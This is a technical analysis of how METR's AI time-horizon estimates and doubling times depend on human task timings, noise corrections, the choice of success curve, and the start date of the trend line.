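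Time horizons also work poorly when a task's length has little to do with its difficulty. If AI models do about equally well on short and long tasks, the success curve is almost flat, and tiny changes in the results can move the 50% point by hours. For this reason, Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with every horizon, particularly as suites grow to include longer tasks.

Estimates also depend on how tasks are scored. When METR judged AI models' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use, for example because it lacks documentation. A suite limited to automatically scored tasks will miss such failures, however long the tasks are.

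Data from inside AI companies suggest a much larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons. METR had no measurement for the frontier on 1 September 2026, so Naam used the ECI to estimate a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real research work and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same AI models gave ratios of 33 and 41.

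Much of the 133-fold gap seems to come from the extrapolation. METR's longest time horizon in November was 27 hours at 50% reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, and for Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon was about a tenth as long. Those ratios would put the best AI models' 80% horizon at roughly three to five hours, or 13 to 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

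That gap is still large, but differences between the tasks could account for a good part of it. METR times outsiders, and on a sample of METR's own code issues, such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by how long their own employees would need, the horizons they measured would be shorter for this reason alone. Some internal tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

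None of this would affect the doubling time if the gap stayed constant. Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But this evidence covers only four months at one company, and employees may have started giving AI harder work as it improved, which would lower the internal figure. Testing each new AI model on the same set of internal tasks would show whether progress is slower on real research than on METR's suite.

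## Time horizons: measured and estimated human times

METR expresses time horizons as the time humans take to complete tasks, so errors in the times it assigns to its tasks carry over to the horizons. Both measured and estimated times can be several times too high or too low. These errors may change a leading AI model's horizon by a third or more, but they seem to affect the doubling time much less.

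### How a task gets its length

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. For HCAST, the largest collection in the first suite, METR used screen and audio recordings to prevent cheating. Participants earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

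Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Fithian. METR sets the task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ times. For example, successes of 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours.

METR has no valid average human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. In TH1, the share was 12%, and METR based those estimates on similar tasks and on quality-assurance runs that had not followed the strict timing rules. If METR timed people on all the one-step SWAA questions in TH1.1, as it had in TH1, about 41% of the other TH1.1 tasks have estimated lengths.

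Estimates are especially common for long tasks, as Cotra points out, probably because these cost more to time and people fail them more often.

METR gives every task in RE-Bench, the collection of machine-learning research problems, a length of eight hours. It uses the human attempts to set the pass mark, which is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If those people were unusually good or bad at a task, the pass mark would be too high or too low, but the length would still be eight hours, so checking the recorded times would not reveal the error.

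### What happens to failed attempts

For HCAST, METR used 286 successful attempts out of about 460. It left out the others because the person failed or because the attempt had a problem, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Leaving out failures tends to make tasks look shorter than they are, because slow people are more likely to give up.

Suppose four people attempt a task, and two of them give up after six hours:

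| Person | Time needed to finish | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | Succeeds |
| B | 4 hours | Succeeds |
| C | 8 hours | Gives up after 6 hours |
| D | 16 hours | Gives up after 6 hours |

The geometric mean of the two successful times is 2.8 hours. If all four people had finished, it would have been 5.7 hours, twice as long. Counting the two failures as successes at six hours gives 4.1 hours, which is still too short. Statisticians call times like C's and D's censored, meaning we know only that each person needed more than six hours. A fit designed for censored data can use that information without assuming a value for the full time.

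Whether to count failed human attempts depends on what a task's length is supposed to mean. Someone who lacks a necessary skill might never finish, and METR's average describes how long the task takes people who can do it. Counting failures comes closer to how long a typical hired professional would need. It also treats people and AI models more evenly, because an AI model's failures always lower its score.

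METR wrote in its March note that accounting for failed attempts would be reasonable, but was too large a change to make there. ErnestScribbler made this change in November and found that it raised AI models' horizons by 28 to 47%. That would raise a published horizon of 12 hours to about 15 to 18 hours.

### How noisy the times are

To measure the noise in human times, METR compared successful attempts at the same task. It assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of the true length. To check experts' estimates, it used tasks that were estimated first and successfully attempted later. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4.

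Averaging several attempts reduces the noise. METR's figures imply the following:

| Source of the length | Standard deviation of the natural logarithm | 80% of lengths fall within |
|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | a factor of 2.7 |
| Two successful attempts | 0.55 | a factor of 2.0 |
| Four successful attempts | 0.39 | a factor of 1.6 |
| An expert's estimate | 1.05 | a factor of 3.8 |

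An estimate is therefore less reliable than a single timed attempt, and much less reliable than an average of four. Estimates may be even less reliable for the tasks that still depend on them, because nobody finished some of those tasks, and METR could check estimates only on tasks that somebody had finished.

A bell curve may also understate how often a time is badly wrong. korenblit, a data science undergraduate who built a statistical model that allows for errors in human times, found more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, especially very slow attempts, though METR thought the curve fitted the attempts reasonably well. korenblit also tried assuming larger errors in the estimates, with only about 60% within a factor of 3 rather than the 70% METR's figures imply, but the results changed little.

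### Why the longest tasks are probably overestimates

Random errors make some recorded task times too long and others too short, but the longest recorded times are mostly too long. Suppose an expert estimates the lengths of 20 tasks that all really take eight hours. With METR's error for estimates, about two tasks would be estimated at just over two hours or less and about two at more than 30 hours, so selecting the tasks with estimates above 30 hours would select only eight-hour tasks that had been overestimated.

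Real suites contain tasks of many lengths, but the same thing happens because very long tasks are rare. More medium-length tasks get pushed up into the longest group than there are truly long tasks to fill it. If both the true lengths and the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the best guess at a task's true length $T$ is

$$\ln T = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(\ln T_{\text{rec}}-\mu)$$

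$T_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded length, $\mu$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the logarithms of the true lengths, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. The fraction is always less than 1, so the best guess is closer to the average than the recorded length is.

Suppose the average task takes an hour and one standard deviation is a factor of 5. If an expert estimates that a task takes 24 hours, the best guess of its true length is about 9 hours. If the 24 hours is instead the average of four successful attempts, the best guess is about 20 hours. A task suite whose long tasks mostly have estimated times could therefore considerably overstate how long those tasks take.

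These errors mainly affect the best AI models, because they are the ones that succeed at the longest tasks. TH1.1 has 19 software engineering tasks with recorded lengths above eight hours. Cotra says Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. A model that solves a nine-hour task gets too much credit if METR has recorded the task as taking 24 hours.

Noise has the opposite effect on 80% horizons. Some tasks with short recorded times actually take much longer, so AI models fail them more often than expected. This makes the models seem unreliable on short tasks, which lowers their 80% horizons. METR thinks these horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though anything from no change to 50% longer is possible.

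### Capping lengths at eight hours

METR tried two corrections for overestimated task lengths. The simpler one reduced every length above eight hours to eight. This lowered recent AI models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, which would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to between 10 and 11. Older AI models' horizons changed less.

Some horizons stayed above eight hours even with the cap. METR takes this as a sign that a few greatly overestimated tasks do not explain the long horizons. That seems right, but a horizon above the cap is an extrapolation, because the capped data contain no tasks of that length. The result shows that the AI model succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks, but it is weak evidence of how far above the cap the model's horizon extends.

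The cap corrects some tasks too much and others too little. METR believes that several tasks take eight hours or more, so the cap understates their length. The cap also fails to correct a task that truly takes two hours but is recorded as taking six.

### Adding noise to find out what noise does

METR's other method is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but an analyst can add more and see how the horizons respond. If extra noise makes a horizon longer, the noise already in the data has probably made it too long as well. METR did this in five steps:

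1. It estimated how much noise the data already contain, using the standard deviations in the table above. It treated the SWAA times as exact, because METR had timed those questions differently and they hardly affect the results.
2. It multiplied the length of every other task by a random factor. The strength of this extra noise is $\lambda$, and $\lambda = 1$ adds as much variance as the data already have. METR created 200 noisy datasets for each value of $\lambda$.
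3. It recalculated the AI model's horizon on each dataset and divided it by the original horizon.
4. It fitted a curve to these ratios, assuming that they grow or shrink exponentially with $\lambda$:

$$\frac{h_\lambda}{h} = e^{c\lambda}$$

5. It extended the curve back to $\lambda = -1$, where the noise should be gone. The corrected horizon is $h\,e^{-c}$.

With METR's standard fit, the noise correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies that adding as much noise as the data already contained lengthened the horizon by about 57% on average. With only private tasks, the reduction was 26%. METR roughly summarizes that noise correction could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%.

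The uncertainty is very large. When METR doubled the noise, the middle 95% of results ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. Reversing those changes would give a reduction of 0 to 60%, the range METR says it cannot rule out. The method also assumes that the exponential curve holds below $\lambda = 0$, where there are no data to check it.

The corrected figure is more believable because a second fit gives nearly the same result after correction. In this fit, METR used a single slope for all AI models, so each model's success rate falls equally fast as tasks get longer. Before the correction, it gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, more than three and a half hours below the standard fit. The correction lowered this by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, within a quarter of an hour of the standard fit's corrected figure. Noise in the human times may therefore explain much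 of the disagreement between the two fits. But both corrections assume the same amount of noise, so they could be wrong in the same way.

Correcting for noise lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from the published 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while counting failed attempts raises it by 28 to 47%, by ErnestScribbler's estimate. If the two effects multiply, the horizon would be about 10 to 11 hours, close to the published figure, but the effects may interact in ways that multiplication misses.

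### From human times to the doubling time

METR's SIMEX analysis covered the horizons of individual AI models but not the trend across them. ErnestScribbler estimated how uncertainty in human times affects the trend, accounting for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that nobody had completed. All of ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The code for this work is public, and AI wrote nearly all of it.

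Including the uncertainty in human times made the confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider. If that applies on a logarithmic scale, an interval would widen from a factor of 2 in each direction to a factor of 2.2. The effect is small because independent errors combine by adding their variances. A 14% wider interval implies that the human times contribute about 30% as much variance as the sources METR already counted, which fits METR's view that the choice of tasks matters more.

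Systematic errors have a larger effect on horizons because they don't average out. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for an error as large as the spread between people. METR's own measurement of that spread is similar, a factor of 2.2 for one standard deviation.

An error of this size is plausible. METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would take, because the people it hires have less context than professionals doing similar work in their usual jobs. But a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so at the 3.6-month doubling time Kinniment and colleagues report, it would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months.

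The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times because METR compares every AI model with the same set of times. An error common to all the tasks therefore shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

Counting failed attempts raises some horizons more than others, but the differences have little effect on the doubling time. If the 28% increase applied to the oldest AI model in a two-year trend and the 47% increase to the newest, the trend would gain 0.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons double 6.7 times in two years, so the doubling time would fall by only about 3%.

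METR's noise correction could change the trend's slope more, because it had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. With the corrected horizon for Opus 4.6, the pace since the November 2023 version of GPT-4 would be one doubling every 3.9 months instead of every 3.6. A line fitted to all the models from that period would change less, since most of their horizons need little correction. The estimated pace over the last few releases could change much more.

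### Stronger people on harder tasks

ErnestScribbler identified one bias that could change the doubling time but could not test for it. METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short relative to those for short tasks. Horizons would then appear to grow more slowly than they do.

For example, suppose the people who attempted eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted one-minute tasks. The slower group would need 16 hours for the tasks recorded as eight hours. The recorded lengths, from one minute to eight hours, span 8.9 doublings, but timing a single group on every task would give 9.9. If the bias built up evenly over that range, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true doubling time of 3.2 months.

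The ability of the people who were timed may have varied with task length. METR says that some tasks have no recorded times because nobody chose to attempt them, which suggests that people had some say in which tasks they did. If so, they may have attempted difficult tasks mainly when they had the right expertise. Even if tasks were assigned at random, the strongest people would be the most likely to finish a hard task, so averaging only the successful times would create a similar bias.

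Differences in experience could also make some recorded times too long. According to METR, the people who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. Less experienced people probably take longer, which could affect the recorded times between two and four hours, where most of TH1's tasks were cybersecurity contests.

Testing for this bias requires knowing who made each attempt. If enough people attempted both short and long tasks, an analyst could estimate each person's speed and each task's length together, much as the ECI estimates AI models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties together. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed for this test. In future suites, METR could reduce this bias by randomly assigning people to tasks within their field and counting failed attempts.

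## How task results are turned into a time horizon

After running an AI model on its tasks, METR fits a curve of success against task length and uses it to calculate a time horizon. The choice of curve affects the result less than the choice of tasks does. For Claude Opus 4.6, one of the AI models most sensitive to the choice of curve, reasonable curves give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5.

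### The success curve and its two parameters

An AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. In METR's March note on modelling assumptions, the probability $p$ that an AI model succeeds at a task with human time $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

This is the same S-curve that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The parameter $h$ is the 50% horizon, because $p$ is one half when $t = h$. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both parameters separately for each AI model, choosing the values that maximize the weighted log-likelihood:

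$$L = \sum_i w_i\left[S_i\ln p_i+(1-S_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

$S_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that succeeded, and $w_i$ is the task's weight, which is smaller for tasks from large families. The logarithms penalize confident mistakes heavily. The penalty for a failure is 3.9 points if the curve gave a 98% chance of success, and 6.9 points if it gave 99.9%.

Solving the first equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $q$:

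$$h_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4. With a 12-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)<sup>1/0.6</sup>, or about 1.2 hours. A steeper slope brings the two horizons closer together:

| Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 20 seconds |
| 0.8 | 12 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.3 minutes |

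Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.6. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because a modest change in slope changes them sevenfold, as the last column shows. In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. If even 2% of the tasks were broken and impossible to complete, no AI model could exceed a 98% success rate, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

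With only two parameters, the curve can't fit short and long tasks separately. Kwa notes that an AI model that gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon may have a shorter 80% horizon as a result, because the extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve. Results on long tasks can also lower the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, but its published 50% horizon was 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model's failure on every two-to-four-hour task. The S-curve could not drop that sharply, so the best fit underestimated the model's success rate on shorter tasks.

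Kwa thinks a more flexible curve would be better, but METR had too few tasks to fit many more parameters. METR also wanted a method that was easy to understand, and its analysis already required about 300,000 fits, mostly for the confidence intervals.

This particular S-curve is an assumption that doesn't follow from how AI models work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares it with an exponential decay, in which each extra minute a task takes a human lowers the AI model's chance of success by the same proportion. On a collection of mathematical programming problems, both curves ranked the AI models similarly and gave 50% horizons of the same order of magnitude, but the curves differ more at other success rates. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, exponential decay gives an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, more than three times the 80% horizon from an S-curve with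 a slope of 0.6.

### The penalty METR removed in March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code did not maximize $L$. It maximized

$$C\,L-\beta^2$$

with $C$ set to 10. The second term penalizes steep slopes. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a fit from reacting too strongly to sparse data. METR concluded that using it here was a mistake, because it made every curve slightly too flat.

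Flattening a curve can raise or lower the 50% horizon, depending on where most of the data lie. If a strong AI model succeeds at 70% of three-hour tasks and its curve has to pass through that point, flattening the slope from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the horizon from 8.7 hours to 12.3 hours. A weak AI model that succeeds at 30% of 15-minute tasks has its 50% point at a shorter length, so the same change lowers its horizon from 5.2 minutes to 3.7 minutes.

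The penalty therefore tended to lengthen the horizons of strong AI models and shorten those of weak ones. As a result, removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, changed those of older models less, and made the trend less steep. Removing it also generally raised the 80% horizons, especially for older models.

A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If Opus 4.6 had received the full cut, its uncorrected horizon would have been 15 hours instead of 12. The pace would have been one doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 3.6, measured from the 4-minute horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The mistake therefore mattered for estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon but hardly changed the growth rate.

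### Why failing easy tasks can lengthen a horizon

The standard curve also predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. With a 12-hour horizon, a slope of 0.8 predicts one failure in about 190 attempts at one-minute tasks, while a slope of 0.6 predicts one in 53. If an AI model fails more often than the steeper curve predicts, the fit becomes flatter, because a flatter curve gives those failures a higher probability.

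For a strong AI model, a flatter curve means a longer 50% horizon, as with the penalty. Results on very long tasks could correct this, but TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so failures on short tasks can shift the curve's estimates for long ones.

METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this added successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Making an AI model more reliable on easy tasks could therefore shorten its headline 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 was the only model METR checked whose 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

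### Which curve predicts best

METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit. One used the same slope for every AI model. Another capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on an easy task would affect the fit less. Others used S-curves that approach 100% more slowly, or minimized squared errors, which penalize confident mistakes less. The most flexible methods dropped the S-curve and estimated success from tasks of similar length.

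For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most lowered its 50% horizon, and many raised its 80% horizon. Other AI models' horizons generally changed less. METR published noise-corrected horizons for several of the curves, along with the size of each correction. Reversing the corrections gives these approximate horizons for Opus 4.6:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
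|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Same slope for every AI model | 8.3 hours | 96 minutes |

METR compared the curves' accuracy by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. Using the same slope for every AI model gave the lowest error on both measures. Most of the other versions of the S-curve, including the standard one, did about equally well.

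METR also found that predictions kept improving as it pulled the individual slopes closer to their average, so a penalty on the slopes can be useful. But METR's original penalty pulled them towards zero without good reason.

A shared slope makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every AI model. That fraction is about a fifth in METR's shared-slope fit, which matches the usual ratio in METR's 2025 results but is twice the ratio the standard fit gives for Opus 4.6. Using a shared slope amounts to treating Opus 4.6's unusually flat curve as noise.

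The held-out test supports this, but it is weak evidence that Opus 4.6's true horizon is closer to 8 hours than to 12. The test covers AI models and tasks of every kind, while the two fits for Opus 4.6 differ mainly on long tasks, and the suite has few of those.

### A tenfold disagreement about 80% horizons

Reanalyses of METR's data disagree more at success rates further from 50%. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used an item response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon could then mean either the length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds at 80% of all tasks.

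The second kind of horizon is shorter. Suppose an AI model has a 95% chance of success on half of the tasks of some length and a 45% chance on the other half. On a task halfway between them on the difficulty scale, it would have an 80% chance. But its average success rate across the tasks is only 70%, so the tasks would have to be shorter for it to average 80%.

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. With Moss's model, the horizon was 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and less than one minute for a random task. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

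METR researchers replied that their curve uses every attempt at every task, so it already reflects the mixture of easy and hard tasks at each length. Moss agreed that METR's method does not describe a task of average difficulty, but doubted that it properly describes a randomly chosen task. A statistician who works with METR had also built a Bayesian model with the same random-task definition as Moss. It gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

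The statistician suggested that the disagreement might come from the dataset. Moss's model treats errors in experts' estimates of task length as real differences in difficulty, which makes tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times measured from human attempts, so these errors could have a large effect.

Estimates of the growth rate differed much less. Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's estimate of about 4 months. A tenfold error at every date would change the level of the 80% horizons but not their doubling time.

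### How the choice of curve compares with the choice of tasks

METR's March note, which ranks the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, gives these rough effects on recent AI models' horizons:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Not given separately |
| Shape of the curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
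| Leaving out public tasks | Usually 5 to 10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Mostly down |
| Noise in task lengths | Down about 30% at the frontier (0 to 60%) | Up about 20% (0 to 50%) |
| Family weighting, or dropping the SWAA questions | Under 10% | Under 10% |

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the factor of 1.5 between curves equals about two months of progress. The results from all the reasonable curves fall well within the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra gives for Opus 4.6. For users of METR's chart, the choice of task suite is therefore a bigger concern than the choice of curve.

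Another sample of tasks could raise or lower a horizon, but most of the alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons, so METR's standard curve may overestimate the horizons of the newest AI models. The published intervals don't include this possible bias, because METR uses the same curve every time it resamples the tasks.

Some of the effects in the table overlap. Correcting for noise in the task lengths brings the four curves for Opus 4.6 to within about 15% of each other, so applying the full reduction for noise and then another for the curve would probably lower the horizon too much. The choice of curve changes horizons less than does the systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler tested.

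### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

All of METR's logistic fits assume that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in their reanalysis of METR's data. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve $f$, which they estimated from the data:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

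Here $\alpha$ is an AI model's ability, and $\beta$ and $f$ are the same for all AI models. If $f$ is a straight line, this becomes METR's shared-slope fit. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarities within task families and between an AI model's repeated attempts at a task. Those attempts all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

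The estimated curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

In the flat region, an AI model's horizon can also grow very quickly even if its ability improves steadily. The new method changed horizons most for AI models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, many from the GPT-4 period. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. A trend that starts with GPT-4 thus begins where horizons are hardest to interpret. For the strongest AI models, the old and new success curves are nearly the same.

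Nguyen and Fithian tested their fits by predicting results on task families left out of the estimation. Both versions had better average scores than METR's shared-slope fit on all 12 measures. The measures combine four ways of scoring predictions with three ways of weighting the tasks, so they are not independent. Most of the improvement came from AI models in the middle of the ability range, and for most individual models the uncertainty was too large to establish any improvement.

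The scores are good evidence that a bent curve describes METR's tasks better than a straight one. But the held-out task families come from the same suite, so the same bend might not appear with other tasks. The scores also don't test whether human time measures the ability people care about. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work and that METR measured the human times well enough.

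They also do not dispute the exponential trend. Neither METR's method nor theirs uses release dates to calculate horizons, so the steady growth is not built in. Their estimates of ability, once rescaled to METR's chart, matched it almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than their own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track growth in general ability on these tasks better than it tracks how long humans take to do the tasks that AI can complete. This difference could matter more as METR adds longer tasks, because difficulty may level off or rise sharply again beyond the current 30-hour limit.

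## Which AI models and start date set the doubling time

In March 2025, METR announced that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. On the enlarged suite, TH1.1, the doubling time is 196 days for AI models released from 2019 to 2025, but 131 days for those released since 2023. Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year at the first rate and 6.9-fold at the second. Starting the trend line in 2023 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by a third, far more than any of ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times did.

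### Nine doubling times from one project

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives both TH1.1 figures. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* gave a figure for each recent year. Poleg's *Old/New* gives figures from METR's results file up to April 2026.

| Given by | Task suite | AI models released | Doubling time | 95% interval |
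|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | TH1 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 171 to 249 |
| METR, March 2025 | TH1 without SWAA | 2023 to early 2025 | 191 days | |
| METR, March 2025 | TH1 | 2024 | 104 days | |
| ryan_greenblatt | TH1 | 2024 | about 185 days | |
| ryan_greenblatt | TH1 | 2025, to August | about 135 days | |
| Tadepalli | TH1.1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| Tadepalli | TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
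| Poleg | TH1.1 | 2019 to April 2026 | about 188 days | |
| Poleg | TH1.1 | 2023 to April 2026 | about 129 days | |

Doubling times estimated from a single year are the least stable. METR's first figure for 2024 was 104 days, its revised paper gave 143, and ryan_greenblatt got about 185. METR's revision changed the long-run figure only from 212 days to 207. A year contains so few leading AI models that a small change in the data or method can change the slope a lot.

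The two TH1.1 intervals don't quite overlap, since one ends at 161 days and the other begins at 162. If METR calculated them by resampling tasks, as it did in the paper, chance in the selection of tasks probably doesn't explain the difference. The lines cover different periods, and horizons grew faster in the later one.

### Why METR went back to 2019

In exploratory work, METR tested nine AI models from 2023 and 2024, using only the longer tasks. Horizons doubled about every six months, but the error bars were very wide, and keeping only the 2024 releases shortened the doubling time to about three months. METR judged that no extrapolation from such data would be robust, so it wrote the one-step SWAA questions to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the trend back to 2019, a start date it had not originally planned.

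A longer window makes the slope less sensitive to an error in any one model's time horizon and averages over several ways of improving AI. METR thought that reinforcement learning for long sequences of actions might explain the faster growth since 2024, and that the gain from it could be a one-time gain. A forecaster who expects that gain to run out has a reason to prefer the trend line that starts in 2019.

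The early part of that line is thin, however. Only three AI models represent the years before GPT-4, and METR had to make allowances for all of them:

- GPT-2 could not run METR's agent software, so METR gave it a score of zero on every task in HCAST and RE-Bench. Removing these imputed zeros had a negligible effect.
- Some SWAA questions are multiple choice, with a 25% chance of a correct guess. According to METR, this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.
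- OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR tested later substitutes that OpenAI described as equivalent, and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If the substitutes were better than the originals, the line starts too high and rises too slowly.

TH1 also has few tasks between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes. GPT-2's horizon is two seconds and GPT-4's is about five minutes, so METR had little data for measuring the models that came between them.

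### What argues for 2023

GPT-4 was the first AI model in the series to complete some of the longer tasks. A trend line that starts with GPT-4 compares AI models on similar work throughout and does not depend on combining results from one-step questions with results from real projects. It also better reflects the current pace, which matters most for forecasts of the next year or two.

The start date of the trend has a large effect on forecasts. METR's first paper extrapolated the full trend and gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for the first AI model with a one-month horizon (167 working hours). When it extrapolated only the trend of 2024 and early 2025, it put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028. METR had much less confidence in the second forecast because it was based on only six AI models.

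Starting in 2023 also creates a measurement problem. GPT-4's horizon falls between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that Nguyen and Fithian found to be almost flat, so some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 may reflect only small gains in ability. The flat range cannot explain the fast pace since then. OpenAI's o1 was already past it in December 2024, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026.

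### Dropping an AI model or moving the start

One way to test whether a trend depends on a single AI model is to leave each one out in turn and refit the line. METR's first paper lists horizons for six AI models released between March 2024 and February 2025, from Claude 3 Opus at 6.4 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes. A line fitted to all six gives a doubling time of 112 days. Leaving out any one of them gives between 107 and 118 days, so the estimate doesn't seem to depend much on any single model.

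Extending the window backwards gives a very different impression:

| First AI model in the fit | AI models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 6 | 112 days |
| GPT-4, later version (November 2023) | 7 | 146 days |
| GPT-4, original version (March 2023) | 8 | 194 days |

Including the two versions of GPT-4 lengthens the estimated doubling time by more than 70%. The line through the six later AI models, extended back to March 2023, predicts a horizon of about 46 seconds for the original GPT-4, while METR measured about five minutes. GPT-4's successors improved little on METR's tasks for the next year. Starting the estimate in March 2024 excludes that slow year but includes the rapid growth that followed.

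An analyst cannot detect the start date's effect on the doubling time by leaving out one AI model at a time, because every version of the test covers the same period. The analyst also needs to vary the start date.

The example also helps explain why the doubling time since 2023 fell from 191 days on TH1 to 131 on TH1.1. METR's new tasks lowered both GPT-4 readings to about four minutes. Changing only those two readings in the eight-model fit shortens the doubling time from 194 days to about 165. Faster growth during 2025 probably explains much of the remaining drop.

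### Which AI models enter the line

METR fits its trend to AI models at the frontier. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) counts 15 that METR labelled as state of the art, and cites an *R*² of 0.98 for the line through them, so release date explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of their horizons. Poleg's chart similarly keeps only the longest horizon to date among 26 AI models. METR has also measured AI models behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, but these have no effect on a line fitted only to the frontier.

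This rule works well for tracking what the best available AI can do. It also makes progress look smoother than it is across all releases, because records can only go up. The high *R*² is therefore weak evidence that AI models in general improve steadily.

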